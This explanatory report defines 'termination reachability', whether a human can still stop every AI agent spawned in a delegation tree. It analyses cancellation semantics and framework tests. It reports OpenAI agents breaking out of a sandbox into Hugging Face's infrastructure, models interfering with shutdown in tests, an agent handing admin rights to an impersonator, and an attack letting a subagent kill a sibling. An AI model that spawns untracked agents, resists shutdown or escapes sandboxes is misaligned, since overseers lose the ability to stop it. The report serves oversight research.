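# Termination reachability: whether a human can still stop every agent that an AI agent has started

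## Agents that start other agents, and the ways to stop one

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model pursues a goal over many steps, with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser, a code interpreter or a payment account. Many agents can also start other agents and give them part of the work, and those agents can sometimes do the same. One person's instruction can therefore start a whole tree of agents. Termination reachability means that an accountable human can still stop every agent in that tree. The field has no settled term for this property, so this report uses a descriptive one. Closely related concepts include recursive interruptibility, the requirement that the power to turn off an agent extend to the agents it has started, and cascading revocation, in which withdrawing a permission also withdraws every permission derived from it.

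Spawning an agent means causing a new one to start. An agent's descendants are the agents it spawns, the agents those spawn, and so on. The human root is the accountable person whose instruction started the whole tree of agents. A stop path is a way for a given person to end a given agent, whether or not it runs through the agents in between. A dependable stop path has to meet five conditions, including that it covers every agent and that nothing starts up again afterward.

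### What an agent consists of

"Agent" can mean a product or one running copy of it, and the running copy is what a human needs to stop. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call the running copy an agent instance: the model and its supporting software as set up for a particular user, with its own interaction history, tools and memory. They compare instances to the process IDs that an operating system uses to tell running programs apart. Two instances of the same model can have different users and behave differently, so a reason to stop one may not be a reason to stop the other. The comparison with processes is imperfect because a provider may compute the next steps of several instances together on the same chip, and then nobody can stop just one of them by switching off the chip.

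An instance has four parts. The model reads the record so far and produces the next step, often a request to use a tool. A program around the model, usually called the harness, carries out the request, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. Credentials (tokens, keys or certificates) let the agent use outside services. One or more machines run the model and the harness.

Developers can choose how tightly to couple these parts. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company's engineers rebuilt its hosted service for long-running agents. Their early version kept everything in one container, a sealed-off environment on a server, and when the container failed, the session was lost. The later version separates the event log, the harness and the sandbox (where the model's code runs), and keeps credentials out of the sandbox's reach. If a harness crashes, a new one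 reads the log and resumes from the last event. This makes the service more reliable, and it also means that an agent can continue after any one program or machine fails, as long as its log survives.

The parts can also have different owners. Anthropic lets customers of this service choose between a cloud sandbox and one on their own infrastructure. If they use their own, the model runs on one company's hardware and the tools run on another's.

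### Why agents spawn others, and what a child receives

Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a running log of AI tools, noted in March 2026 that coding agents widely supported "subagents", the usual name for agents that another agent starts. A model can take in only so much text at once, and a subagent can keep some of that text out of its parent's context. Anthropic's developer guide gives the example of a research assistant that reads dozens of files in a separate conversation and returns a short summary. Subagents can also work in parallel, so a code review that runs a style checker, a security scanner and a test-coverage agent together takes as long as the slowest of them. A subagent can have specialised instructions and fewer tools than its parent. Limiting its tools is partly a safety measure, since an agent that can only read documents cannot overwrite one by mistake.

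Products differ in who decides to start subagents. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, starts them only when the user explicitly asks, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*, and its default settings allow one layer of children and six open threads at a time. In Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent, the model decides when to start subagents and how many. By default, Claude Code allows three layers below the main conversation and 20 subagents at once, with no limit on the total over a session. Anthropic's hosted service allows one layer of delegation, but an agent there can also write a program that runs many more agents in the background, without the model directing each step. These limits apply only to agents that the product itself starts, so they don't cover an agent that a subagent sets up somewhere else, such as on a rented server.

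By default, a child agent in these systems gets much of its parent's access but little of its context. A Claude Code subagent normally runs on its parent's model, with most of the same tools and the same permission settings, but starts with only the task message its parent wrote and standing material such as project instructions. A "fork" instead copies the whole conversation. Codex children inherit the sandbox policy and any permission choices the user made during the session. In the hosted service, according to Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, all agents in a session share one sandbox, one file system and one set of stored credentials, but each keeps a separate conversation history. Developers can restrict some of this, for example by giving a child fewer tools.

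Parent agents get little information back from the agents they start. In Claude Code, the child's intermediate steps stay in its own conversation, and only its final message returns to the parent. The harness has more information than the parent model and shows the user a tree of nested subagents with a count of descendants, but the tree can include only agents that the harness started.

### Maria and her four agents

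Maria, the human root, starts agent A on a hosted model, which its provider runs and A reaches over the network. A starts B, which uses A's credentials. A also passes a subtask to C, an agent that another company runs. B rents a server and starts D there on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

| Agent | Who runs it | Model | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Maria | Hosted | Those that Maria gave it |
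| B | Maria, through A | Hosted, by default the same as A's | A's |
| C | Another company | That company's choice, perhaps unknown to Maria | The other company's, plus anything A hands over |
| D | B, on a server that a hosting company owns | Open-weight, on that server | Whatever B put there, possibly including A's |

C belongs in the tree because A's request causes an instance to start work on the subtask, even though Maria has no account with the company that runs C. D is awkward because B's final message to A might not mention the server, in which case neither A nor Maria would learn from it that D exists.

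### The four things that someone can cut

To stop an instance, someone can end its process, revoke its credentials, cut off its access to the model, or shut down or disconnect the machine. Different parties can take these steps. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in December 2023, distinguishes the model developer, the deployer that builds and operates the system around the model, the user, and the compute provider that operates the hardware.

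The most direct way to stop an agent is to end its process, which the user or the deployer can normally do. In the agent framework of Cloudflare, a company that hosts programs for developers, a parent agent can abort a child agent by name. According to Cloudflare's *Sub-agents*, the child stops immediately, and so do any agents it has spawned. But its stored data remain, and the child restarts the next time its parent calls on it. A separate command also deletes the data. A parent does not automatically list or control the longer-running jobs, called workflows, that its child has started.

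Claude Code can also leave things behind when an agent stops. A background subagent can leave a shell command running after its own turn has ended. If the main agent stops a subagent and later sends it a message, the subagent resumes. If the user stopped the subagent, Claude Code refuses the message, and the main agent can't resume the subagent until the user has done so by hand. Ending a process can therefore leave behind a saved history, valid credentials and other programs that the agent launched. If Maria ends A, B stops only if the software passes the stop command on to it, and C and D keep running elsewhere.

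The issuer (a bank, a cloud company, a code-hosting site) and the account holder control an agent's credentials. Shavit and colleagues distinguish revoking credentials, which halts one category of actions, such as payments, from terminating the agent altogether. An agent without its bank token can still compute, edit files in its sandbox and use any other valid credential. Ending the process but leaving the credentials active may be more dangerous. Anthropic's engineers warned of this risk in their early design, which ran model-written code in the same container as the tokens. An attacker who obtained those tokens could start new, unrestricted sessions and delegate work to them. In Maria's tree, revoking A's credentials also takes them from B, but C keeps its own company's credentials, and D can keep running its model without any of these.

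The provider of a hosted model can refuse requests from an account. Maria or the deployer can get much the same effect by withdrawing the key that the agent uses to call the model or, in some products, by setting a spending cap. The agent can't take another step without a model, but the harness, the log and any commands already under way remain. The software may also handle the loss as an ordinary fault. For example, Claude Code users can set up a chain of fallback models, and if a subagent's model becomes unavailable, the program tries each of these in turn until one works. A subagent could therefore continue if someone had blocked only one model, but not if the provider had closed the account and also supplied every model in the chain. A and B depend on a provider in this way, but D does not, because its model is on the rented server.

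Shutting down the machine ends everything that runs on it, and the agent does not have to cooperate. The machine's owner controls this, so Maria can shut down her own computer and the hosting company can shut down a rented server. Doing so may also stop other people's work on the same hardware, and it does not affect anything located elsewhere, including logs, credentials and copies of the agent. In Anthropic's hosted service, losing a container is routine. The harness reports a failed tool call, and if the model tries again, a new container can start from a standard recipe. Disconnecting the network is weaker than shutting down the machine, because local processes keep running. For D, though, shutting down the machine is the obvious option. The hosting company or anyone who controls the rental account can turn the server off, provided that somebody knows which server it is.

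Shavit and colleagues want deployers and the operators of data centres or chips to also be able to stop an agent when its user cannot or will not. They suggest automatic shutdowns when risk indicators cross a threshold, such as an influx of new jobs from unknown accounts, similar to the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange. They acknowledge that operators would have to know roughly which agents run on their hardware, which can intrude on users' privacy.

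Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent that someone turns off while it is arranging a five-person meeting, after it has sent two of the invitations. They propose that agents prepare a fallback in advance, which in this case would be a script that tells the two invitees the meeting may not happen. They add that as tasks grow more complex, the fallback might itself need an agent to carry it out. Stopping the first agent would then start another, and someone would need a way to stop that one too.

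### Where the question comes from

The concern is older than today's agents. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators step in to correct it, even though rational agents have default incentives to resist shutdown. They analysed utility functions, mathematical statements of what an agent prefers, that were meant to make an agent shut down safely when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. They also required that the shutdown behaviour carry over when the agent creates new subsystems or modifies itself. This has to be a separate requirement because an agent that is merely indifferent to its own shutdown has no particular reason to make sure that the agents it builds will shut down too.

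Shavit and colleagues treated this as a practical matter for people who deploy agents. They wrote that interruptibility "should likely also extend recursively" to any sub-agents that an agent has initiated, and that the original user should be able to terminate all of them gracefully. They also wrote that people might lose the ability to stop an agent because society had come to depend on it, as it does on the electric grid, or because the agent had copied its own code to facilities beyond its initiator's reach. D is similar to the second case but milder, because B has not copied itself, but an agent that Maria set in motion now runs on a machine she did not choose.

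The white paper gives no method for meeting the recursive requirement. It lists as an open question how deployers can ensure that agents spawn only sub-agents that people can turn off in the same way. This is fairly easy for B, because the harness that runs A also starts B and can keep a handle on it. It is harder for C and D, because the deployer of A does not control the other company's systems, and B can create D without a special spawning tool if it can pay for a server and connect to it. A restriction on spawning would therefore have to cover ordinary purchases and messages. Shavit and colleagues note more generally that an agent could get around a hard-coded restriction by causing another party to take the forbidden action. They recommend strong network controls and sandboxing against this, but doubt that current sandboxes can effectively contain highly capable agents.

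## The test: can a human still stop every descendant?

Shavit and colleagues wanted the original user to be able to end every sub-agent, but checking a system for this requires a more exact definition. An instance is live if it is running or waiting for something to wake it. A tree of agents has termination reachability at a given moment if every live instance in it has a stop path from some accountable human. Each stop path must meet four conditions: the human is permitted and able to give the order (authority), no agent has to cooperate (independence), the stop takes effect within a stated limit (time), and nothing restarts or spawns afterwards (finality). The fifth condition, coverage, is that every live instance has such a path, so the tree lacks termination reachability if even one does not.

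Existing definitions mostly concern one agent at a time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as the ability of human operators to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, using mechanisms that the agent cannot tamper with. This is broader than termination, but a system could meet the definition for agent A without guaranteeing that humans can stop the agents that A has started.

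### Who started an agent and who can stop it

A spawn graph records who started whom. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026), a security analysis of multi-agent frameworks, defines it as a set of agents and a set of directed edges, where an edge (x, y) means that x is the parent of y. When x spawns y, the graph gains the agent y and the edge (x, y). The paper assumes that each subagent has exactly one parent, which makes the graph a tree. A graph of authority need not be a tree, because permissions can come from several sources at once. In Maria's case, the edges run from Maria to A, from A to B and C, and from B to D.

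The same model defines the power to terminate separately from parentage. By default, an agent may end another if it has a "kill" capability and is either the other's direct parent or the main agent at the root of the tree. If A is the main agent and has this capability, it may therefore end B, C and D. But A is software, and humans appear in this model only as users whom some agents may talk to, so the rule leaves open whether any person can stop D.

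That question can be answered with a control graph, in which an edge from a person to an instance means that the person can stop the instance. Maria has edges to A and B. The staff of the company that provides their model also have edges to A and B, since they can refuse requests from either instance. Someone at the other company has an edge to C, and someone at the hosting company has an edge to D. None of these edges has to follow the line of descent. The hosting company can turn off D's server without knowing that B rented it or that Maria exists.

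In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke out of their sandbox and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face did not need to know who had started the agents to shut them out, but it could control only what they did on its own systems and could not terminate them.

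Maria may also know about D and still be unable to stop it. Suppose that B keeps a perfect log, and Maria reads in it that B started D, at what time and on which server. If B set up the rental account and she does not have the password, she cannot turn the server off herself. She can use the log to find out which company to call, and the company might stop D.

### The five conditions

A stop command can work on every agent it covers and still miss others. Suppose Maria has a command that ends every agent on her harness's list at once and for good, whatever the agents do. D is not on the list, so D keeps running. A person can stop an instance without knowing its ancestry, but needs some way to identify or reach it, such as a process number, an account or a server address. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) pairs the ability to interrupt individual agents with reliable tracking of every sub-process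 that they have started or delegated to others "elsewhere within the sandbox". That tracking would not cover D, which is outside any sandbox that Maria controls. Even when all the agents are known, some common software has no command to stop the whole group. *Airlock* (2026), which compares the stop controls of several frameworks, reports that the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for communication between agents from different vendors, can cancel one task but has no command to cancel all of them, so an operator has to list the tasks and cancel each one.

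A stop path requires authority, which means that the same person has both the permission and the ability to use it. A technician at the hosting company may be able to switch D's server off in seconds, while company policy forbids cutting off a paying customer without a formal complaint. If nobody else has access, only authority is missing. Without this condition, the test would be too easy to pass, because somebody could in principle cut the power to almost any data centre. Perez offers some evidence that authority is a problem in practice. He had two language models code about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213 of them, of which roughly 80 percent involved no stop at all. Where a stop had been possible but absent, the missing element for informational, economic and societal harms was mostly legal or institutional, meaning that some capacity to intervene existed but nobody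 had clear authority to use it. For physical harms and agentic systems, the missing element was mostly technical capacity. The incidents cover AI systems of all kinds, so the figures don't show how often trees of agents lack a stop.

A stop is not independent if it only asks the agent to stop. In the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools and data, the receiver of a cancellation may ignore it and "is not obligated to actually stop the work", as *Airlock* quotes the specification. Even if an authorised person sent such a message to every agent and they all complied at once and permanently, the stop would still depend on their compliance. Ordinary bugs are enough reason to avoid this. Some models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down in published tests, sometimes despite explicit instructions to allow it, although the scenarios were artificial and nobody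 knows how often this happens in real use.

The usual remedy is to put the stop mechanism where the model's output cannot affect it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* tells developers to build shutdown mechanisms as system-level privileges outside the agent's reasoning loop. Perez explains that this can work because the program that carries out the model's requests is conventional software, so someone can halt the system by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces. This holds only as long as the agent cannot alter those controls.

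Someone has to choose a limit for the time condition, and the right limit depends on what the agent can do before it stops. Perez imagines an agent that liquidates an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. The owner may have a stop that is complete, authorised, independent and final, but still use it too late. *Airlock* reports a milder version of the problem in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel framework, where agents that have already received a message when an operator cancels their group continue until they finish processing it. If that takes two hours and the limit is one minute, the stop fails the time condition even if it meets all the others.

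The limit also has to apply to the whole tree. Suppose an operator can cancel ten agents a minute, and every live agent starts one new agent a minute. Once more than ten agents are live, the tree grows faster than the operator can shrink it, even though each cancellation is quick. *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests that automated oversight systems may need some of the authority to stop agents where no person could react fast enough. An accountable human would decide in advance what triggers the stop.

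The last condition, finality, fails if Maria has the hosting company shut down D's server and a scheduled task restarts it an hour later. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) specifies this condition for a single harness. Once the harness accepts a stop, no tool starts, the harness creates no new request to the model, and that chat's helpers stop too. The harness passed tests of all three requirements, but one stop test failed once in ten grouped runs, and the harness's developers found no cause.

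Permanently stopping every instance may still not stop all their effects, because an agent may already have handed a message, a reservation or a half-completed transaction to a system outside the tree. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that withdrawing permissions from every descendant can miss these, and can also take permissions away from parties that other work depends on. Its protocol aims for quiescence, a state in which nothing on record that carries the withdrawn permission, including transfers in transit, can still complete a protected action. Termination reachability does not require quiescence.

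### One person who can stop everything, or someone for each agent

"Can a human still stop every descendant?" has two meanings. It can mean that one person is able to stop them all, or that each of them has somebody who can stop it, possibly a different person each time. In logical notation, with S(h, x) for "human h has an adequate stop path to instance x", the difference is the order of the quantifiers:

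- Unilateral reach: ∃h ∀x S(h, x). There is one human who can stop every instance.
- Distributed reach: ∀x ∃h S(h, x). For every instance, there is some human who can stop it.

Unilateral reach implies distributed reach, but not the reverse. The definition of termination reachability requires only distributed reach. Shavit and colleagues asked for unilateral reach by the original user.

Every agent may have someone who can stop it even though no one person can stop them all. Suppose that Maria can stop A and B and has obtained the password to D's rental account, while an engineer at the other company can stop C. Maria still cannot stop C, and the engineer cannot stop the rest. This is normal once agents work across companies. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes between kinds of system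 by who governs the agents. In some, one organisation governs every agent and can act on the whole system alone. In federated systems, several organisations share a set of rules, and none of them can act on the whole system alone. In open environments there may be no shared rules. Reid and colleagues warn that a company can move from one kind to another without noticing. For example, a service built for human customers becomes part of a multi-agent system when a customer sends an agent instead.

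Under distributed reach, people have to coordinate to stop every agent. Maria has to learn that C exists and find the person at the other company who can end it. That person has to confirm that she is entitled to ask, which is a real problem. Perez cites a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. The company then has to work out which of its many running instances is handling Maria's subtask, so both sides need to have recorded the same identifier. It has to end that instance and anything C has started in turn, and tell Maria when it has finished. All of this has to happen within the time limit. Perez compares this to stopping a train, where a passenger may see the danger but the alarm has to reach the driver, and controllers have to account for the trains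 behind.

The other company may also not want to stop C, perhaps because it is earning money from the work or doesn't think anything is wrong. If it can refuse, Maria's tree has distributed reach only in the sense that someone could stop C, and she can't be sure that anyone will.

Perez notes that even at a single site, different parties may hold the permissions needed to stop an agent for good. One might control the server and another the backup that would restart the agent, so they would have to act together to stop it permanently. Strictly, no single human can stop such an agent, so a tree that contains it fails the test. One could relax the definition to allow a group acting jointly, but then the stop would depend on everyone in the group being available and willing.

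### How a tree loses the property, and a rule that preserves it

Termination reachability describes a tree at one moment. At noon, Maria's tree might consist of A, B and C, all of which somebody can stop. A minute later, B starts D on a server that nobody else knows about, and the tree loses the property, even though somebody can still stop A, B and C. If D then starts ten agents, the unreachable part grows, and Maria can't slow that growth by stopping A or B. The tree regains the property if somebody finds a way to stop D and all its descendants, or if they all finish and shut down. Passing the test at noon is therefore not evidence that the system would pass it in the afternoon, unless something constrains what the agents can start in between.

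A suitable rule for spawning can provide that constraint. Suppose that at some moment every live instance has an adequate stop path that no agent can remove, and that every new instance starts with one too. The tree then stays reachable, however large or deep it becomes. The argument is by induction over events:

1. When an agent spawns another, the new instance has a stop path because of the rule, and the others keep theirs.
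2. When an instance ends, there is one fewer to stop, and the others again keep their stop paths.
3. Nothing else that an agent does can remove a stop path, by assumption.

So if every live instance had a stop path before an event, every live instance has one after it, and the same reasoning applies to the next event. The second step rules out stop paths that run through other agents. If Maria could stop B only through A, B would become an orphan when A ended. Agent frameworks can leave work running after a cancellation, which *Stop Means Stop* (2026) identifies as a forty-year-old problem in distributed computing.

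*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that enforces something close to this rule. To start a child, an agent must ask the harness, which looks up the parent's grant (the record of what it is allowed to do) and refuses any request that goes beyond it. The grant at the top comes from a human, and no agent can write to it. Agents with the most limited right to spawn can start only children that the harness retires as soon as the call that started them returns. Retiring an agent deletes its grant, so that nothing can run as that agent again, and also retires its descendants, deepest first. This matters because ending processes alone would miss idle agents, which have no process until a background program wakes them when a message arrives or a timer runs out.

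L3M is written in Lean, a programming language whose compiler can check mathematical proofs, and the paper proves that the limits set at each spawn together limit every descendant in the tree. Each descendant's grant lies within the root's stored grant plus the access added at each generation, because a child also receives access to its parent's own branches in the shared code repository. Without that addition, the claim is false one level down. The theorem concerns what descendants are allowed to do, not whether a human can stop them. The paper describes retiring a whole subtree as part of how the system works, but does not list this among its main theorems.

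Each premise of the induction can fail. The starting point has to be true, which requires a complete list of live instances before the rule takes effect. L3M keeps a ledger of every agent it creates. But if D is already running when Maria adopts such a system, the ledger does not include D, and the rule does not apply to D's children.

The rule also has to apply every time an agent starts another agent. In L3M, a human can grant an agent an unrestricted shell, which lets it run any command on the machine. Eisenach and colleagues exclude such a shell from their confinement argument, along with programs outside L3M that write to its data. They also state that they have no safety theorem for a whole session. An agent with such a shell could do what B did, and the ledger would have no entry for the new agent. The proof covers only the approved way to start agents, so its practical value depends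 on how well the system blocks every other way.

The premise that no agent can remove a stop path holds only if the software works as its designers intended. Cai and colleagues demonstrated an attack on OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, in which one subagent terminated a sibling that it had no authority over. If a stop order had to pass through that sibling, the attack would have cut the path. Even a path that no agent can remove may fail when someone needs it. L3M lets a parent give a child a wake-up condition that the child's model cannot cancel. The paper notes that delivery still depends on the background program and that nothing makes the child act on the wake-up, so a stop needs stronger guarantees.

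A stop path can also disappear when the one employee with access to an account leaves, a contract with a hosting company ends, or an administrator's key expires. The induction assumes that none of this happens. In practice, someone would have to check old stop paths from time to time and give important agents more than one.

### Authorisation, attribution and monitoring

An agent's authorisation, meaning its mandate to act, doesn't determine whether a human can stop it. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes a graph that records who may act for whom as agents delegate to other agents. Before an agent uses a resource, the system checks the agent's identity, the authority it has inherited and any conditions on that authority, such as an expiry after ten seconds. The system can then refuse an agent's next request if someone has withdrawn its authority, but D can keep running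 without making any such request. If Maria had explicitly approved D, it would be fully authorised but no easier to stop. She can immediately end a subagent inside her harness, even if it is unauthorised.

Attribution means identifying who is responsible for what an agent did. Shavit and colleagues suggest giving each agent instance a unique identifier, like a business registration, that names the user it acts for. They say it could also include the data centre and chip running the agent, so that people know where to interrupt it. This would connect the spawn graph to the control graph. But they would let many agents stay anonymous to limit surveillance, and an identifier would only help someone find the person who can stop the agent.

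Monitoring an agent is different from being able to stop it. A user can have a second AI system review what an agent does, but Shavit and colleagues warn that a malicious instruction that hijacks the agent may hijack the monitor too. Even a reliable monitor could detect that D is running up a large bill when nobody can stop D. It is also possible that a human could stop every agent in a tree, but nobody is paying attention or the person who should act doesn't. In an example Perez gives from aviation, the rules require pilots to abandon a landing when the approach to the runway is unstable, but they do so only about 3 percent of the time.

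## How a stop order travels down a tree of running agents

Suppose Maria presses stop while A is writing code and B, which A started, is running a long set of tests. This is the easiest part of her tree to stop, because both agents run in one harness on her own computer and no other company has to agree. Her order still has to pass through several layers of software. The harness has to interrupt A and pass the order to B, and B's tests may be a separate program that the harness does not control directly. The order can fail at each of these points, sometimes because of a bug and often because the software's designers chose that behaviour.

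### Stopping a process and its children

An operating system runs each program as one or more processes, and a process can start others. On Linux and other Unix-like systems, killing a parent process does not necessarily kill its children. The kernel, the core of the operating system, gives an orphaned child a new parent, usually the first process started at boot, and the child keeps running. Many background services depend on this because the program that launched them exits long before they do.

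Whether the children stop also depends on how someone kills the parent. A process that receives the termination signal SIGTERM can save its work and stop its children before it exits, or it can ignore the signal. SIGKILL ends the process without letting it run any more code, which makes it the more dependable way to stop one process but leaves that process no chance to stop its children. If Maria force-quits the harness, the tests that B launched may keep running.

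Process groups let someone signal several related processes at once. Pressing Ctrl-C in a terminal interrupts the whole foreground group, so it usually ends a program's helpers too. But a child process can move itself to a new group with a single system call, as background programs commonly do, and then Ctrl-C no longer reaches it.

Linux control groups are harder to leave, because a new process starts in its parent's control group and normally needs extra permissions to move out. An administrator can use one command to kill every process in a control group and the groups below it, including any that start during the kill. Containers combine control groups with a private list of process numbers, and when the first process on that list ends, the kernel kills the rest. If Maria's harness runs A, B and the tests in one container, stopping the container ends them all without any agent's cooperation.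 This does not stop processes on other machines, though, and some container managers automatically replace a container that dies.

These tools often can't single out one agent. In OpenClaw, subagents run in the same process as the gateway, the program that runs the whole system, according to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*. The operating system can end that process and every agent in it, but only the harness can stop B without also stopping A.

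### Cancellation as a request

Inside a process, most cancellation is cooperative, meaning that the running code has to respond to the request by stopping. Many Python agent frameworks use a library called asyncio, in which tasks take turns, switching at marked points, such as when one waits for a reply from a server. Cancelling a task raises an error inside it at the next such point. An ordinary function without these points would hold up every other task, so frameworks usually run it on a worker thread, a separate line of execution within the same process. Python has no supported way to kill a thread from outside, so if the framework cancels the task waiting for the thread, the wait ends but the thread continues until its function returns.

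The protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other work in a similar way. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the harness is a client that sends requests to servers that provide tools. MCP's *Cancellation* (2026) recommends that a server stop working on a cancelled request, free its resources and send no response. The server may ignore the cancellation if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished it or can't cancel it. The client gets no confirmation and should ignore any result that arrives late. A harness that follows this advice could discard the only sign that the work continued after Maria pressed stop.

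A tool's own code usually has to stop it. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation for Ruby, the library gives a tool a cancellation token rather than forcibly ending it. A long-running tool has to keep checking the token so that it can exit early. Without those checks, the tool finishes its work even after it is cancelled.

For longer jobs, a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can return a task number, which the client then uses to ask about progress. MCP's *Tasks*, which defines this extension, does not require the server to stop the work when the client asks it to cancel. After the server acknowledges the request, the task may still have the status "working", and it may end as "completed". The client may delete all its information about the task, including the number, as soon as it sends the request. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, reports that the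 July 2026 revision dropped the method for listing tasks. A client that deletes the number before the task has ended therefore has no standard way to find the task again.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) has a similar rule for tasks that one agent gives another. Under its specification, the server will attempt to cancel a task, "but success is not guaranteed", because the task may have finished or reached a stage that does not support cancellation. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains that the protocol treats the remote agent as opaque. The caller gets the task's status but cannot see the agent's tools, memory or plan, and so cannot tell whether that agent has started helpers. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for the company's own version of the cancel command, tells callers to expect no more updates about a cancelled task if the agent supports cancellation, but an agent that has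 stopped sending updates may still be working.

This cautious wording is justified because the result may already be in transit when a cancellation is sent, and some actions are unsafe to abandon halfway. Even a stricter protocol would depend on every developer following it, since a message cannot force a program on another machine to end. A cancel request therefore fails the independence condition even when it succeeds.

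### What happened when a researcher cancelled running tools

Sajjad Khan, an independent researcher, measured how agent frameworks handle these requests in *Stop Means Stop*, a preprint from July 2026. He built the smallest possible workflow for each test and used no AI model, because he wanted to know what the framework does regardless of a model's output. Each tool added one entry to a log when a real tool would have sent an email or taken a payment. Khan decided in advance that a test failed if an entry appeared after the caller had learned that the run was cancelled or, in the timeout tests, that the time was up.

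The tests covered five Python frameworks and LangGraph.js, the JavaScript version of one of them. Each result was the same in at least three separate computing environments.

| Framework | Cancelled, tool on a worker thread | Cancelled, pure-async tool | Time limit passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Action still happens | Clean stop | Action still happens |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Action still happens | No result | Clean stop |
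| Microsoft Agent Framework | Action still happens | Clean stop | Action still happens |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Action still happens | Clean stop | Clean stop for async tools; refuses to set a limit on others |
| CrewAI | Action still happens | No result | Caller waits past the limit, and the action still happens |
| LangGraph.js | Not applicable | Action still happens | Action still happens |

Tools on worker threads completed their action after cancellation in all five Python frameworks. Pure-async tools use asyncio throughout, which gives them points where an error can interrupt them, and they stopped cleanly in the three frameworks where Khan tested them. LangGraph.js has no such division. Its tool completed the action even though the framework had acknowledged the cancellation, because JavaScript cannot interrupt a promise, the object it usually uses to represent unfinished work. Whether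 Maria's stop works can therefore depend on how a developer wrote a tool and in which language, and she is unlikely to know either.

The frameworks differed more on timeouts. The versions of LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework that Khan tested had no built-in time limit for a run, so he added one using features of the programming language. Those two results are therefore not failures of a built-in timeout. OpenAI's framework avoids the problem because it does not allow a time limit on a tool it cannot interrupt. CrewAI accurately reports the timeout to the caller, but only after the tool has finished, which is too late to help.

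Khan's main finding is that a pause for human approval holds up only its own branch. In every framework that offers approval before an action, another action in the same step went ahead while the human was deciding. He generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows to find which actions could go ahead during a pause. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request and did not depend on it happened during the pause, but none of the 331 independent actions in later steps did. In a tree of agents, this means that if A is waiting for Maria's approval, she can't assume that everything alongside A is waiting too.

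Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a durable-execution engine, which records each completed step so that a long job can survive a crash. He turned off automatic retries so that they could not affect the results. A blocking tool on a worker thread again completed its action after the caller had learned of the cancellation. The same tool stopped in time when it sent regular heartbeats, short messages telling the engine that work is continuing, because Temporal delivers cancellations in its replies to them. A tool that overran its time limit still completed its action. Temporal's documentation describes both behaviours, so they are not bugs. Unlike LangGraph, Temporal did not repeat completed actions when a job resumed.

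These tests show that the failures can occur but not how often they do. Khan also collected 13 public reports from users, which corroborate the failures on cancellation and on repeated actions, and he treats them as a lower bound. The harm he measured from a failed cancellation was limited to one action already in progress, such as sending a single email. He did not test a long-lived child agent, which could call its model again and take many more actions. If a framework runs B inside a function on one of A's worker threads, the same mechanism would probably leave B running after A is cancelled, but the tests did not establish this.

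Khan also built SoundGate, a separate program that must approve every outside action and refuses those from a cancelled run. It blocked all the failures he had measured, as long as every action went through it. SoundGate limits what an orphan can do but doesn't end it, so a cancelled agent could keep running and using computing time.

### Children that outlast their supervisor

In a report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues describe a failure that leaves long-lived orphans. Someone terminates a supervisor agent, and the agents it launched "continue running invisibly and ungoverned". They attribute this to gaps in how an organisation tracks its agents and manages their lifetimes, but give no figures for how often it happens.

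The main control is recursive shutdown, in which a supervisor that is shutting down signals its subagents to do the same. This fails if the supervisor crashes or is killed before it can send the signal. The second control is a time limit on each agent's life. It needs no message from the supervisor, so it would eventually stop an orphan, a subagent left running after its supervisor is gone. The third control caps the number of subagents, the rate of their requests and the resources they use. It does not stop orphans, but it limits the damage they do in the meantime.

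The time limit has to end the agent itself, because a limit on how long the caller waits may leave the agent running. MCP recommends that a client set a maximum time for every request and cancel the request when the time runs out, but the cancellation is only a request to stop, so the work may continue. Ideally, the harness or operating system that runs B would end B when its time runs out, whatever A or the original caller was doing.

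By default, an OpenClaw subagent can outlast its parent even when nothing has failed, because it stays independent when the parent finishes, hands over control or runs out of time. This is useful when A delegates a long job to B and B reports the result to the chat later, but a time limit on A does not stop B. According to OpenClaw's earlier documentation, a subagent had no time limit of its own unless a developer set one.

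An explicit stop goes further, depending on the command. Typing `/stop` in the chat ends the session's current work, clears its queue and cancels its tree of active children. A program can instead send `chat.abort`. If the program includes a run's number, OpenClaw also cancels that run's descendants, but without the number, the command does not reach any children. With `sessions.abort`, a program can cancel the descendants of a whole session, but queued messages stay queued unless it sets another option. If a developer connects the wrong command to Maria's stop button, pressing it could stop A and leave B working.

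OpenClaw reports a partly failed cancellation as an error, and `/stop` gives how many children stopped and how many did not. Maria would then know to try again. The error is more useful than a bare acknowledgement, but she would need other evidence that nothing was still running.

### Stopped agents that start again

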